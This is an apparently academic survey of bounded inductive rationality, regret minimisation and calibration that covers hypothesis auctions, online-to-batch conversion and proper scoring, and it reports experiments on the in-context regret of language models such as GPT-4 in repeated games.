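The agent must also cover every hypothesis in a stated class, such as all those that a computer can evaluate within some time limit. Let $h_t$ be the reward that a hypothesis promises in round t. The agent rejects the hypothesis whenever $h_t$ is greater than $e_t$. It tests the hypothesis by taking the option that the hypothesis recommends, and it keeps a list M of the rounds that count as tests. The hypothesis's record after T rounds is

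$$\sum_{t\in M,\;t\le T}(r_t-h_t).$$

The agent covers the hypothesis if it rejects it only finitely often, or if the record goes to minus infinity over the rounds in which the agent rejects it. Each test lowers the record by at most 1, so an agent that rejects a hypothesis infinitely often must also test it infinitely often.

Following whichever hypothesis has the highest average reward in tests would be simpler, but it can favor a worse hypothesis if the tests happen in rounds with different rewards. Suppose the options give rewards of 0.1 and 0.4 in even rounds and 0.6 and 0.9 in odd rounds. If an agent tests "take the larger" only in even rounds and "take the smaller" only in odd rounds, it sees average rewards of 0.4 and 0.6 and prefers the worse rule. Having each hypothesis promise a reward corrects for this. If a hypothesis recommends the larger option and promises 0.4 in even rounds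 and 0.9 in odd rounds, the agent receives the promised reward in every test, so it can't keep rejecting the hypothesis.

### Betting on a distant digit of π

In round t, let one option pay the $2^t$th binary digit of π and the other a known amount $x_t$. The requirements constrain the agent step by step:

- Without any hypotheses, the agent could always choose the digit and alternate between estimates of 0 and 1. It would not overestimate on average.
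- One hypothesis recommends the sure payment and promises $x_t$. Its record is exactly 0 however often the agent tests it, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimate is at least $x_t$.
- Another recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, its tests pay 0.5 on average, and the record rises by about 0.01 per test. The agent's estimate must therefore eventually stay at 0.49 or above. The same argument works for 0.499 and every other promise below 0.5.
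- In the limit, the estimate is at least the larger of 0.5 and $x_t$. Since the agent may not overestimate, its average reward must be at least as high.

If $x_t$ alternates between 0.3 and 0.7, the agent must average 0.6. Always taking the digit averages only 0.5, as does always taking the sure payment. To reach 0.6, an agent that can't predict the digits must take the digit when $x_t$ is 0.3 and the payment when $x_t$ is 0.7, in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds. A hypothesis that promises 0.6 for the digit loses about 0.1 per test, so the agent may reject it forever.

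### The adversarial offer

Now suppose one option pays 0.5 for certain, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the sure option on this problem and 0 if it does not. An agent that chooses deterministically and knows every mathematical truth knows what its own program will choose. If the program chooses the sure option, the other option pays 1 and is better. If it chooses the other option, that option pays 0 and the sure one is better. So no deterministic agent can know every mathematical truth and always take the best option.

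A BRIA has no such difficulty. The hypothesis "take the sure option, promising 0.5" always yields the reward it promises, so the agent's estimate is eventually at least 0.5. The other option yields 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the agent can average 0.5 only by taking the sure option in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds. A hypothesis that promises 1 for the other option falls short by 1 in every test.

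### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues construct a BRIA by running an auction. Each hypothesis has a budget that starts at zero. In every round:

1. Each hypothesis receives a small allowance.
2. It bids the reward it promises, or its whole budget if that is smaller.
3. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends and adopts the bid as its estimate. The round counts as a test of that hypothesis.
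4. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.

Each hypothesis's allowances must add up to infinity, while the total allowance per round, averaged over the rounds so far, must tend to zero. One suitable rule gives the i-th hypothesis $1/(n i^2)$ in round n.

A hypothesis can't bid more than its budget, so no budget falls below zero. The winning bids therefore can't add up to more than the rewards and allowances that hypotheses receive. Since the winning bids are the agent's estimates, their total exceeds the total reward by at most the sum of all allowances.

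Coverage follows from the same budget accounting. When the agent rejects a hypothesis, the hypothesis's budget must be smaller than its promise, because otherwise it would have bid more. Its total allowance grows without limit, so its budget can stay below its promise only if its losses in tests also grow without limit.

These allowances also determine how fast the agent learns. Suppose two options always pay 0.4 and 0.5, and the first hypothesis on the list recommends the 0.4 option and promises exactly that. A later hypothesis that recommends the 0.5 option can't win until its allowances exceed 0.4:

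| Allowance | Wait if it is fifth on the list | Wait if it is tenth | Total overestimation over a million rounds, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1/(n i^2)$ | 12,000 rounds | $10^{17}$ rounds | 24 |
| $1/(\sqrt n\, i^2)$ | 33 rounds | 430 rounds | 3,300 |

Larger allowances let good hypotheses rise sooner but also let bad ones cost more. The criterion itself sets no deadline.

The agent adds hypotheses to the auction one by one to keep the computation finite. If evaluating a hypothesis takes time of order g(t), the auction takes time of order g(t)q(t), where q may grow as slowly as the designer likes.

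The extra factor q can't be removed entirely. If the agent ran in time of order g(t), some hypothesis in the class could calculate the agent's choice in advance, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. This hypothesis would outpromise the agent infinitely often, but the agent would never test it. The argument requires infinitely many rounds in which the agent has at least two options and its estimate is below 1.

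Stuart Russell and co-authors have a different theory of bounded rationality, in which the designer looks for the best program in a limited class. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that such a program is generally hard to find, whereas the auction works for any class that a computer can list. But the auction is guaranteed to behave well only in the limit.

### Guaranteed and random rewards

Suppose some option in each round yields a reward of at least $L_t$ whenever the agent takes it, and that a hypothesis in the class can identify the option and calculate $L_t$. Then the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average of $L_t$. The proof is the same as for the sure payment, because the agent always receives at least the promised reward when it follows a hypothesis that recommends this option and promises $L_t$.

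This protects a BRIA from Dutch books in the limit. Suppose it gets a reward of 0.5 if it declines all bets and 0.3 if it buys both a rain ticket and a dry ticket at 0.60 each. It may buy the pair many times, but its average reward can't stay below 0.5. Its total loss may still grow without limit.

A similar guarantee holds for options with random rewards. If an option's rewards are independent random draws and a hypothesis can calculate their mean, a BRIA's long-run average reward is at least that mean. For example, a BRIA that repeatedly chooses between a certain reward of 0.6 and a 70 per cent chance of 1 learns to take the gamble almost always.

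The guarantee extends to rewards that are fixed but unpredictable, like the digits of π. Oesterheld and colleagues count a sequence of rewards as random if no rule within a given computing limit can select rounds in advance on which the average reward differs from the stated mean. An inspector uses the same marking rules to test a forecaster. The agent's choice of test rounds is also such a rule, so the average reward on those rounds matches the stated mean.

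### Cooperation between two such agents

When two BRIAs play a game against each other, each eventually averages at least its maximin payoff, the most it can guarantee by always playing one action. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem, similar to those for repeated games. For any joint distribution of play that gives both players more than their maximin payoffs, and whatever classes of hypotheses the BRIAs have to cover, some pair of BRIAs plays with frequencies as close to that distribution as desired.

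The construction can be worked through for the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Mutual cooperation pays 0.6 each, mutual defection 0.2 each, and a lone defector gets 1 while the other player gets 0. The maximin payoff is 0.2. Both agents always state an estimate of 0.4, and a shared random device picks one of these cases each round:

- With probability 0.9, both cooperate, and neither counts the round as a test.
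- With probability 0.025 for each player and each action, that player tries the action and the other defects. The player counts the round as a test of every hypothesis that recommends the action and promises more than 0.4.

Each agent averages 0.575, so it doesn't overestimate. The other player always defects during tests, so a tested hypothesis earns at most 0.2 and its record falls by more than 0.2 each time. Both agents therefore meet the criterion while cooperating in 90 per cent of rounds, and they can raise that share as close to 100 per cent as they like.

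The result depends on which rounds the agents count as tests. If a hypothesis recommends cooperating and promises 0.55, its promise would have held in nine rounds out of ten, but the agent counts only rounds in which the other player defects. The agent can skew its tests this way because the shared device ties them to the other player's moves, which the definition of a test permits. It couldn't do this with digits of π. The theorem shows that the criterion is compatible with cooperation, but not that two agents designed separately would cooperate.

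Some independent evidence suggests that simple learners can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) simulates pairs of Q-learners, programs that keep a running estimate of each action's value and usually take the action with the highest estimate. They often cooperated when the gains from cooperation were large. They had no memory of past play, so they could not have been deterring defection by retaliating. When the estimated value of cooperating fell below that of defecting, both switched to defecting, the estimated value of defecting dropped almost immediately, and they returned to cooperation.

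### The dispute with regret

A no-regret learner almost never cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because it compares its reward with what it would have received by defecting. A BRIA does not make this comparison, which Oesterheld and colleagues argue can be harmful when the environment predicts the agent.

In the adversarial offer, suppose the untaken option's reward does count toward regret. An agent that always takes the sure 0.5 then has a regret of 0.5 a round, since the other option would have yielded 1. The lowest regret a deterministic agent can achieve is 0.25 a round, by taking each option half the time, but it then earns only 0.25 a round. If an agent can choose by tossing a coin the predictor can't foresee, both options are worth 0.5 on average and its regret vanishes.

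Randomising does not remove the conflict in every case. Let p be the probability that the agent chooses option A. A pays 1/4 + p/2, and B always pays p/4 more than A:

| Chance of A | A pays | B pays | Agent earns | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

Minimising regret here means minimising earnings. A deterministic BRIA gets 0.75 whenever it takes A, so it learns to take A almost always.

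The example is a version of Newcomb's problem, in which an opaque box contains a million dollars only if a predictor expected the agent to leave behind a second box containing a thousand. BRIAs learn to leave the thousand because they earn more in the rounds when they do. Evidential decision theorists endorse this choice, while causal decision theorists reject it because it can't change what is already in the opaque box. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) argues that both schools misdescribe how the environment depends on the agent.

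An agent that gives up the comparison can do badly against a hostile opponent. In matching pennies, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, any single action can lose every time, so the maximin payoff is 0. The folk theorem therefore allows a pair of BRIAs in which one wins only 10 per cent of rounds, while a no-regret learner would win about half. Oesterheld and colleagues do not want to require randomisation, partly because an agent might not have random numbers that its environment can't predict.

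Two cooperating BRIAs also fail Nau and McCardle's test of joint coherence. An outside observer who bets on defecting instead of cooperating wins 0.4 from each player whenever both cooperate. But the payoff of these bets depends on what a player would have earned by defecting while the other still cooperated, which the theory leaves undefined. The pair is incoherent only if choosing to cooperate commits a player to accepting such a bet.

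### Beyond one step

Because the criterion is myopic, it does not penalise an agent for making its own later options worse. If a first move makes every later option yield a reward of 0.1, an agent that makes that move and then estimates 0.1 forever is still a BRIA. External regret has the same gap, as Arora and colleagues show with an adversary that looks only at the first move.

An auction for multi-step plans would need a rule for who owns a reward that arrives later. *The Hyena problem in long-term planning*, a post based on joint thinking with Sam Eisenstat, describes a difficulty with a rule that the owner must sell to anyone who offers more than it paid. Suppose an action on day 1 leads to a coin toss on day 2 and a reward on day 3 of 15 for heads or 5 for tails. A sensible bidder would pay up to 10 for the right to that reward. A "hyena" offers slightly over 10 after heads and nothing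 after tails, so the sensible bidder gets about 10 or 5, or 7.5 on average. It will then bid only 7.5, and an action worth 8 would win.

If owners can refuse to sell, an early rich bidder can hold on to long plans and use the income to keep rivals out. The post suggests letting bids depend on the coin, but bidders would then have to track details that don't affect the expected value.

Competition among hyenas might help, since several bidders who saw heads would push the price towards 15, and the original bidder would then recover 10 on average. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, describe an auction of this type, in which the highest bidder at each step pays the previous winner for the right to act and collect the next reward. They argue that in equilibrium each bid equals the expected value of all future rewards, but the hyena problem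 arises before the market reaches that equilibrium.

*Economy of Minds* (2026) runs a similar auction among prompted language models and proves that models whose bids exceed their expected payoffs eventually go bankrupt. This result assumes that situations recur and payoffs don't drift, but the BRIA criterion requires neither.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* leaves open whether a stronger criterion could make the agent's estimates coherent with one another. A BRIA estimates only the reward of the option it takes, so nothing yet links its valuations of a rain ticket and a dry ticket. The paper also leaves open whether the frequencies of play converge to Nash or correlated equilibria. The criterion alone does not ensure this, because the cooperating pair plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, whose only correlated equilibrium is mutual defection.

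## What long-run guarantees imply about a trained model

The learners described so far keep learning while someone tries to exploit them, whereas developers usually train a neural network, then fix its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and put it to use. Even if the training procedure had vanishing regret, concluding that the finished system is nearly coherent requires several further assumptions, and some of them fail.

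The premise has some support. Networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, which after each batch of examples moves the parameters a small step in the direction that most reduces the loss on that batch. Orabona analyses almost the same rule against an adversary who picks the losses. If every loss is convex (its graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points), regret after T rounds is at most $DL\sqrt T$, where D is the greatest distance between two permitted parameter settings and L is the steepest slope of any loss. With D = 10, L = 1 and a million rounds, the bound is 10,000, or 0.01 a round.

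### From a learner to a snapshot

This bound covers the whole sequence of parameter settings, and a deployed model is only one of them. Online-to-batch conversion turns the bound into a guarantee for a fixed model. Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile (2001), in *On the Generalization Ability of On-Line Learning Algorithms*, derived early results of this kind for arbitrary online learners. The basic argument assumes that the examples are independent draws from one distribution:

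- The snapshot used in round t depends only on earlier examples, so example t is as new to it as any future case. On average, its loss on example t equals its loss on new cases.
- Averaged over all snapshots, the expected loss on new cases therefore equals the learner's average loss during the run. This is at most the regret per round above the expected loss of any fixed setting.
- If the loss is convex, a model whose parameters are the average of all the snapshots does at least as well as the snapshots do on average.

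Without convexity, the last step of the argument fails, but a snapshot picked at random still has the same expected loss (*Adaptive Weighted Averaging*, 2026). Developers more often keep the last snapshot, which "generally comes with no theoretical guarantees", according to *From Online to Batch Learning with Cutoff-Averaging*. Averaging helps the classic Perceptron, an early linear classifier, because its error typically fluctuates widely from round to round. A variant with smaller steps typically improves steadily, and its last snapshot beats any average. Later researchers have obtained guarantees for the last snapshot too, according to *Efficient Logistic Regression with Mixture of Sigmoids* (2026).

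A forecaster can be calibrated over a whole run even if no snapshot of it is calibrated. Suppose half of all days are cloudy and half are stormy, and it rains on 30 per cent of cloudy days and 70 per cent of stormy ones. On odd rounds the forecaster says 0.5 for cloudy days and 0.7 for stormy ones, and on even rounds it says 0.3 and 0.5. Over the run it is calibrated, because the days with a forecast of 0.5 are half cloudy and half stormy, so it rains on half of them. A snapshot from either kind of round, used alone, would say 0.5 on half of all days, and on those days its forecast would be off by 0.2 from the true rate of rain.

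A predictor that picks one of the snapshots separately for each forecast is calibrated. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) therefore averages the predictors over all rounds to achieve multicalibration, meaning calibration within each of many groups of cases. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) proves a similar guarantee for an averaged predictor on independent examples.

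After the conversion, the guarantee no longer holds for every sequence. Suppose a forecaster learns to say 0.3 in a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, and is then frozen and used in a town where it rains on 60 per cent. A bettor who buys one ticket every morning wins 300,000 over a million days. Vovk's defensive forecaster, which keeps updating, would lose at most 500 to the same bettor in any town.

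A developer who retrains a model every few months is again running an online learner, but each release is only one round. With ten actions and ten rounds, the exponential weights bound on regret is 0.96 per round, barely below the maximum possible regret of 1 per round.

### What the average can hide

An average regret of 0.001 per round adds up to 1,000 over a million rounds. The learner may match the best comparator on 999,000 rounds and lose one unit more than the comparator on each of the other 1,000, which could be all the questions about one rare disease. If it beats the comparator on some rounds, it can fail on more than 1,000 others with the same regret.

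Such offsetting is impossible if the benchmark is a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, since under a proper scoring rule no other forecaster has a lower expected loss on any individual case. Suppose a model's average loss is 0.001 higher than this benchmark's. Its average excess loss is then at most 0.01 on a kind of case that makes up a tenth of the data, 0.1 on one that makes up a hundredth, and 1 on one that makes up a thousandth.

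The same arithmetic gives a limited guarantee when the mix of cases changes. If no kind of case becomes more than c times as common, and the true probability in each case stays the same, the average excess grows by a factor of at most c. An opponent who chooses the questions can make c very large, for example by asking only about the rare disease.

### Patterns that no comparator exploits

A model can also have zero regret and still lose steadily to a bettor who uses a pattern outside its comparator class. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with logistic regression, which multiplies an input x by a weight, adds a constant and converts the result into a probability with a fixed S-shaped curve. Half of the cases are negative, with x spread evenly between −3 and 1, and the other half are positive, with x spread evenly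 between −1 and 3.

The true probability of a positive case is therefore 0 when x is below −1, 0.5 when x is between −1 and 1, and 1 when x is above 1. The S-shaped curve can't follow these steps. The weight with the lowest expected cross-entropy (minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened) is about 1.45, with a constant of zero. Its forecasts rise from 0.19 to 0.81 as x goes from −1 to 1, although the true probability stays at 0.5. A bettor who sells a ticket whenever the forecast is between 0.50 and 0.81 wins about 0.17 per ticket on average.

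No other choice of weight and constant would have a lower expected loss. A constant forecast of 0.5 is also in the class and is perfectly calibrated, but its loss is higher, so minimising the loss does not select it.

### When the outcomes react

Ordinary regret, unlike policy regret, ignores how the environment would have reacted to different play. Write $f_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ for the loss in round t, which may depend on everything the agent has done so far. External regret compares the agent's total loss with

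$$\min_y \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},y),$$

whereas policy regret compares it with

$$\min_y \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y,\dots,y).$$

Arora and colleagues note that a learner can lower its external regret by reducing its own loss or by making the alternatives look worse. If the adversary always responds to some action by giving every action a loss of 1 in the next round, a learner that keeps repeating that action has almost no regret.

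In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a no-regret learner that faces grim trigger has a policy regret of about 2 a round.

Arora and colleagues handle opponents with a short memory by having the learner hold each action for a block of rounds and giving it only the block's average payoff. Suppose the opponent plays tit for tat and each block lasts 100 rounds. If the learner cooperates for a block after defecting for one, it gets 0 once and 3 ninety-nine times, an average of 2.97. If it defects for a block after cooperating for one, it gets 5 once and 1 ninety-nine times, an average of 1.04. The learner can now discover that cooperating is better.

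If the original regret is of order $\sqrt T$, blocks of length τ give a policy regret of about $\sqrt{T\tau} + Tm/\tau$, where m is the number of past rounds the opponent remembers. For T = 1,000,000, τ = 100 and m = 1, this is about 20,000, ignoring constants. The method doesn't help against grim trigger, which has unbounded memory.

This problem doesn't arise when a model learns to predict existing text, because the text doesn't change in response to the model's predictions. But after deployment, customers, competitors and other AI systems can adjust to what the model does.

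### Deep networks

The proof of the regret bound for gradient descent relies on convexity at one step. If a loss is convex, its slope at the current setting gives a lower limit on the loss everywhere else, so when another setting is much better, the loss must slope down towards it. A network's loss need not have this property. For example, a tiny network that multiplies two weights, v and w, can have the loss $(1-vw)^2$. At v = w = 0 the slope is zero in every direction, so gradient descent started there never moves and has a loss of 1 in every round, although the loss at v = w = 1 is 0. Developers avoid this particular problem by starting from random weights, but the bound still doesn't cover the large networks in use.

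Guarantees for finite lists of actions don't require convexity, and a network stored on a computer has finitely many parameter settings. A billion parameters of 16 bits each allow $2^{16{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ settings. Exponential weights could treat each setting as an action and bring its average regret below 0.1 within about 4 trillion rounds. However, it would have to run all of these networks in every round.

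A frozen network can nevertheless act as a learner if its input includes a record of earlier rounds. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (Park and Ozdaglar, 2026) studies a network with one attention layer, the component language models use to combine different parts of their input. The network takes the past losses of each action as input and outputs probabilities for the next round. Its training loss is the square of its regret on random problems. At one parameter setting, the slope of this loss is zero and the network plays exactly as exponential weights would. With several attention heads and a loss based on swap regret, a similar setting reproduces Blum and Mansour's algorithm.

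At those settings the network has the algorithms' guarantees even though its parameters no longer change. The theorems show that training could stop at those settings, but they don't show that it will reach them. Park and Ozdaglar also cite experiments in which the regret of ordinary language models grew in proportion to the number of rounds.

### When minimising a loss makes a model calibrated

The best case for the inference concerns calibration, and it requires neither convexity nor a regret bound. A strictly proper loss has its lowest expected value only when the forecast equals the true probability. Błasiok and colleagues start from the fact that, under such a loss, a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no rule of the form "replace forecast p by κ(p)" would lower its expected loss. A decision tree, for example, sorts cases into groups and makes one forecast for each. Minimising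 the loss sets each forecast to the outcome's frequency in that group, so the tree is calibrated on its training data even if the groups are crude.

For models that are only nearly optimal, they define the post-processing gap as the most that the expected squared loss could fall if someone added an adjustment η(p) to each forecast p, where η never changes by more than p does. They prove that

$$(\text{smooth calibration error})^2 \;\le\; \text{gap} \;\le\; 2\times(\text{smooth calibration error}),$$

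with the error measured per case. The left-hand inequality converts a bettor's winnings into an improvement of the model. Suppose a bettor who buys η(p) tickets at forecast p, with stakes between −1 and 1, wins β per case on average. Add βη(p) to each forecast. The expected squared loss changes by

$$-2\beta\,E[(y-p)\,\eta(p)] + \beta^2E[\eta(p)^2] \;\le\; -2\beta^2+\beta^2 = -\beta^2.$$

If no such adjustment could lower a model's loss by more than 0.0001, the model therefore loses at most 0.01 per case to any bettor of this kind. The same relationship holds for cross-entropy if the adjustment applies to the log-odds instead of the probability. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends the result to forecasts with many outcomes, such as the next word of a text.

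Logistic regression fails this test because its class does not contain the adjusted models. If a class does contain them, and a designer minimises squared loss plus λ times a measure of complexity that rises by at most 1 with each adjustment, then no adjustment can lower the squared loss by more than λ, since otherwise the adjusted model would have a lower penalised loss than the minimiser. The smooth calibration error is therefore at most $\sqrt\lambda$.

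That result assumes access to the true distribution. Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *$L_2$-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, prove a version for finite samples and a standard $L_2$ penalty. On the training data, the smooth calibration error is at most $\sqrt{\lambda+e}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty and $e$ is how far training stopped short of the minimum. On new data, the bound has additional terms that shrink as the sample grows. In their simplest example, one of these terms is more than $12/\sqrt n$, so the bound can guarantee an error of 0.01 only with over 1.4 million examples. They also show that many common model classes don't contain the adjusted versions of their own models, and for these classes they prove only a slower rate.

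The argument is informal for large networks. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that a few extra layers could carry out any simple adjustment to a network's predictions, so a developer who had trained the network well would already have achieved the resulting reduction in loss. They call a related idea, that gradient descent itself would achieve such reductions, "informal and speculative". Their account fits the record of image classifiers. Earlier classifiers memorised small datasets, so their loss was near its minimum on the training data but not on new cases, and they were poorly calibrated. Newer ones learn from so much data that their losses on training data and new cases nearly coincide.

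### Training on rewards

Language-model developers usually follow prediction training with reward training, in which a person or program scores the model's outputs and the training procedure makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The calibration result applies to this stage only if the scoring rule is proper.

Suppose a model is right 60 per cent of the time and states its confidence in each answer. A grader gives 1 point for a right answer and adds 0.1 if the model sounds certain. Claiming 99 per cent confidence every time averages 0.7 points, while honestly stating 60 per cent averages 0.6. Under this reward, a calibrated model has a regret of 0.1 per answer, and a no-regret learner would become overconfident. If the reward is instead 1 minus the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), stating 60 per cent averages 0.76 and claiming 99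 per cent averages about 0.61.

Reward training also gives the learner less feedback than prediction training. In prediction training, the loss function determines the loss that every possible forecast would have received. A reward scores only one output, so the learner must try other outputs to find out whether they are better. Even low swap regret on rewards doesn't protect the learner from a bettor whose winnings don't affect the reward.

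### Which assumptions hold

| Assumption | Prediction training | Reward training | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model keeps updating | Yes | Yes | No, except through its input |
| Cases come from one fixed distribution | Roughly, if the developer shuffles the data | Often not, since the model's own outputs shape later cases | Not guaranteed |
| Rare failures matter only in proportion to their frequency | Yes, for the average loss | Yes, for the average reward | No, if an opponent can repeat one case |
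| The comparator class covers the opponent's strategy | Only for patterns the network can represent | Only for patterns that affect the reward | Unknown |
| Outcomes do not react to the model | Yes, for existing text | Often not | Often not |
| The model learns what alternatives would have earned | Yes | No | Rarely |
| The loss is convex, or the options are few | No | No | Not relevant, as learning has stopped |
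| The score is proper | Yes, for cross-entropy | Only if the designer makes it so | Not relevant |

Whether a trained model is hard to exploit then depends on which exploitable patterns training removes. On the optimistic view, every exploitable pattern is also a chance to lower the loss, so enough training removes it. The inequality with β² proves this for bettors who see only the forecast. A similar argument applies to Dutch books. If a model prices a rain ticket and a dry ticket at 0.60 each, its squared losses on the two total 0.52 whatever the weather, and prices of 0.50 would reduce the total to 0.50.

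On the pessimistic view, training removes only the patterns of error that occur often enough. Suppose it rains on half the days in the town with the 0.60 prices, and the model also says 0.60 on equally many other questions, of which 70 per cent come true. Its forecasts of 0.60 are then calibrated, and changing them all to some other number would not help. If the town accounts for one question in 100,000, correcting its prices lowers the average loss by only one ten-millionth. A bettor who finds the town can sell the frozen model both tickets and win 0.20 every day.

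The disagreement is largely about generalisation. A network that learned from common questions that the probabilities of "rain" and "dry" add up to 1 may apply the rule in towns it has never encountered, while one that learned each probability separately will be incoherent wherever data were scarce. A developer can't tell from regret bounds which kind of network they have, because the two could have almost the same training loss.

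## Regret, calibration and consistency measured in language models

No theorem establishes how exploitable a particular trained network is, so researchers test language models directly. They put the history of a repeated game in the model's prompt, ask for its next move, add the result to the history and ask again. The model's parameters stay fixed, so whatever it learns during the test comes from its prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning.

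### Testing for vanishing regret

In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) mainly tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o, with three weaker models for comparison. In each round, the model received the losses for two actions from all earlier rounds, on a scale from 0 to 10, and gave its probability of choosing each action. The researchers prompted it to use this history but did not mention regret. Some loss sequences were random, some followed a steady trend and some moved in waves.

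Vanishing regret is a claim about an endless run, and an experiment has to stop. Park and colleagues therefore used two statistical tests:

- The trend test counts the rounds in which average regret fell. If rises and falls were equally likely, 18 or more falls in 24 steps would occur only about 1.1 per cent of the time.
- The regression test fits total regret after t rounds to a power of t and checks whether the exponent is below 1.

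Both tests are lenient enough to pass an agent whose average regret always stays above 0.5. An agent with total regret 0.5t + 1 after t rounds passes because its average regret, 0.5 + 1/t, falls every round and the added 1 pulls the fitted exponent below 1. The size of the exponent is more informative than whether the agent passes.

With the full history in the prompt, over runs of up to 200 rounds, the models passed in most cases. GPT-4 sometimes had lower regret than two standard no-regret algorithms, exponential weights and follow-the-perturbed-leader, which adds random noise to each action's total loss and picks the lowest. For runs of 500 rounds, Park and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the total loss of each action, since the cost of resending the whole history grows with the square of the number of rounds. The fitted exponents were:

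| Losses | GPT-4o | Exponential weights | Perturbed leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, uniform | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Random, Gaussian | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Steady trend | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Waves | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

Doubling the number of rounds cuts average regret by about 10 per cent if the exponent is 0.85 and by 24 per cent if it is 0.60. For GPT-4o, the regression on the steady trend and the trend test on the waves were also not statistically significant.

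The models also played one another in six types of two-player game, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, and in 100 randomly generated games with three or four players. Their regret usually grew sublinearly and was often lower than that of the algorithms.

### Sequences that defeat the model

GPT-4 did well on some sequences that defeat simple learners. If the better action alternates every round, a learner that always picks the action with the lowest total loss so far can be wrong every time, but GPT-4 recognised the alternation and predicted it. In a harder version, the alternation stopped partway through and one action stayed better for the rest of the 500 rounds. GPT-4 did better than the best fixed action when its prompt contained the full history, but much worse than the no-regret algorithms when it contained only the total losses. Exponential weights uses only these totals, but they don't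 show the pattern that GPT-4 had relied on.

GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo also did poorly on two other loss sequences. In one, the better action still alternated, but the losses were noisy and changed size over time. In the other, an adversary saw the model's probabilities and then assigned a loss of 10 to the likelier action and 0 to the other. A model that puts a probability of 0.7 on one action in every round loses 7 a round, while one of the two fixed actions loses at most 5 on average, so the model's regret is at least 2 a round. A model can limit this regret by keeping its probabilities close to 50–50, as exponential weights does when it adjusts slowly. In 20 runs of each sequence, neither test rejected the hypothesis that the models' regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds.

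These two failures are enough to show that GPT-4 is not a no-regret learner, no matter how many random sequences it handled well. The adversary that defeated it follows a one-line rule. All the models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer models might well recognise that rule.

Park and colleagues also suggest why a model trained to predict text might resemble a no-regret algorithm. Suppose the training text contains sensible choices by people who knew their true losses, along with incomplete and noisy reports of those losses. A model that learns to predict the choices from the reports has to allow for what the reports leave out. It then chooses as if it had added noise to the total reported loss, as follow-the-perturbed-leader does. They call this account hypothetical because the companies that built these models have not published how they trained them.

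### Training on regret itself

The same paper proposes a remedy called regret loss. The developer generates random loss sequences, lets the model play them, and adjusts its parameters to reduce a function of its regret. No one needs to label the correct action in each round. After this training, transformers, the type of network behind current language models, achieved sublinear regret on both of the sequences where GPT-4 had failed to.

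Park and Ozdaglar, two of the same researchers, report that a 2025 follow-up used regret-based signals in post-training, which adjusts a model that has already learned to predict text. Models trained this way adapted successfully in single-agent tasks.

A theorem of July 2026 leaves open whether training brings a one-layer network to the setting at which it plays according to exponential weights, which the researchers who proved the theorem call smoothed fictitious play. They tested this by training the network from random parameters, with three actions and 20 rounds, and repeated the training three times. On average, the trained network's probabilities differed from those of the best-fitting exponential weights rule by 2.7 per cent of the total probability. Networks with two and four layers had a regret of about 4.4 and 4.3 after 20 rounds, against 7.0 for choosing uniformly at random.

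Trained networks also played each other at a version of rock–paper–scissors with unequal stakes. Over 20 rounds, switching to the best fixed action would have gained the one-layer network 0.083 a round and the two-layer network 0.047. It would have gained players who always chose uniformly at random 0.111.

A second design, trained on swap regret, nearly matched Blum and Mansour's algorithm. The most a player could have gained by replacing one action with another was 0.063 with this design and 0.062 with the algorithm. The design needed a correction to reach 0.063, which multiplies the learned adjustment speed by the number of actions. Without the correction, the possible gain was 0.097, not far below the 0.111 of uniform play.

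These networks are far smaller than any language model, and they trained on Gaussian losses with full information about every action. The experiments do show that a network can acquire a learning rule during training and keep using it after its parameters are fixed.

### The same model with a different record

The regret measured for a language model depends on the prompt as well as the model. Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, had 18 copies of GPT-4o choose routes through a small road network for 40 rounds. The first game had two routes, each with a cost of 210 plus 10 for every traveller on it. In equilibrium, nine travellers take each route and everyone has a cost of 300. If 17 take the same route, each of them has a cost of 380. Any one of them would have had a cost of 230 on the other route, so each has a regret of 150.

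This is regret against the best route in each separate round, a stricter standard than external regret.

The experimenters presented the history in eight formats, formed by combining three choices:

- The prompt contained either the whole conversation, including the model's own earlier reasoning, or a summary with a few lines for each past round.
- It reported either the agent's payoffs or its regrets.
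- It showed either everyone's choices or only the agent's own.

The summary made the largest difference. With it, about 40 per cent of travellers took the less crowded route in an average round, compared with about 15 per cent with the whole conversation and 50 per cent in equilibrium. Regret was four to five times lower. Goodyear and colleagues suspect that the full conversation makes the agents short-sighted. When every agent moves to the route that was less crowded last time, that route becomes the crowded one.

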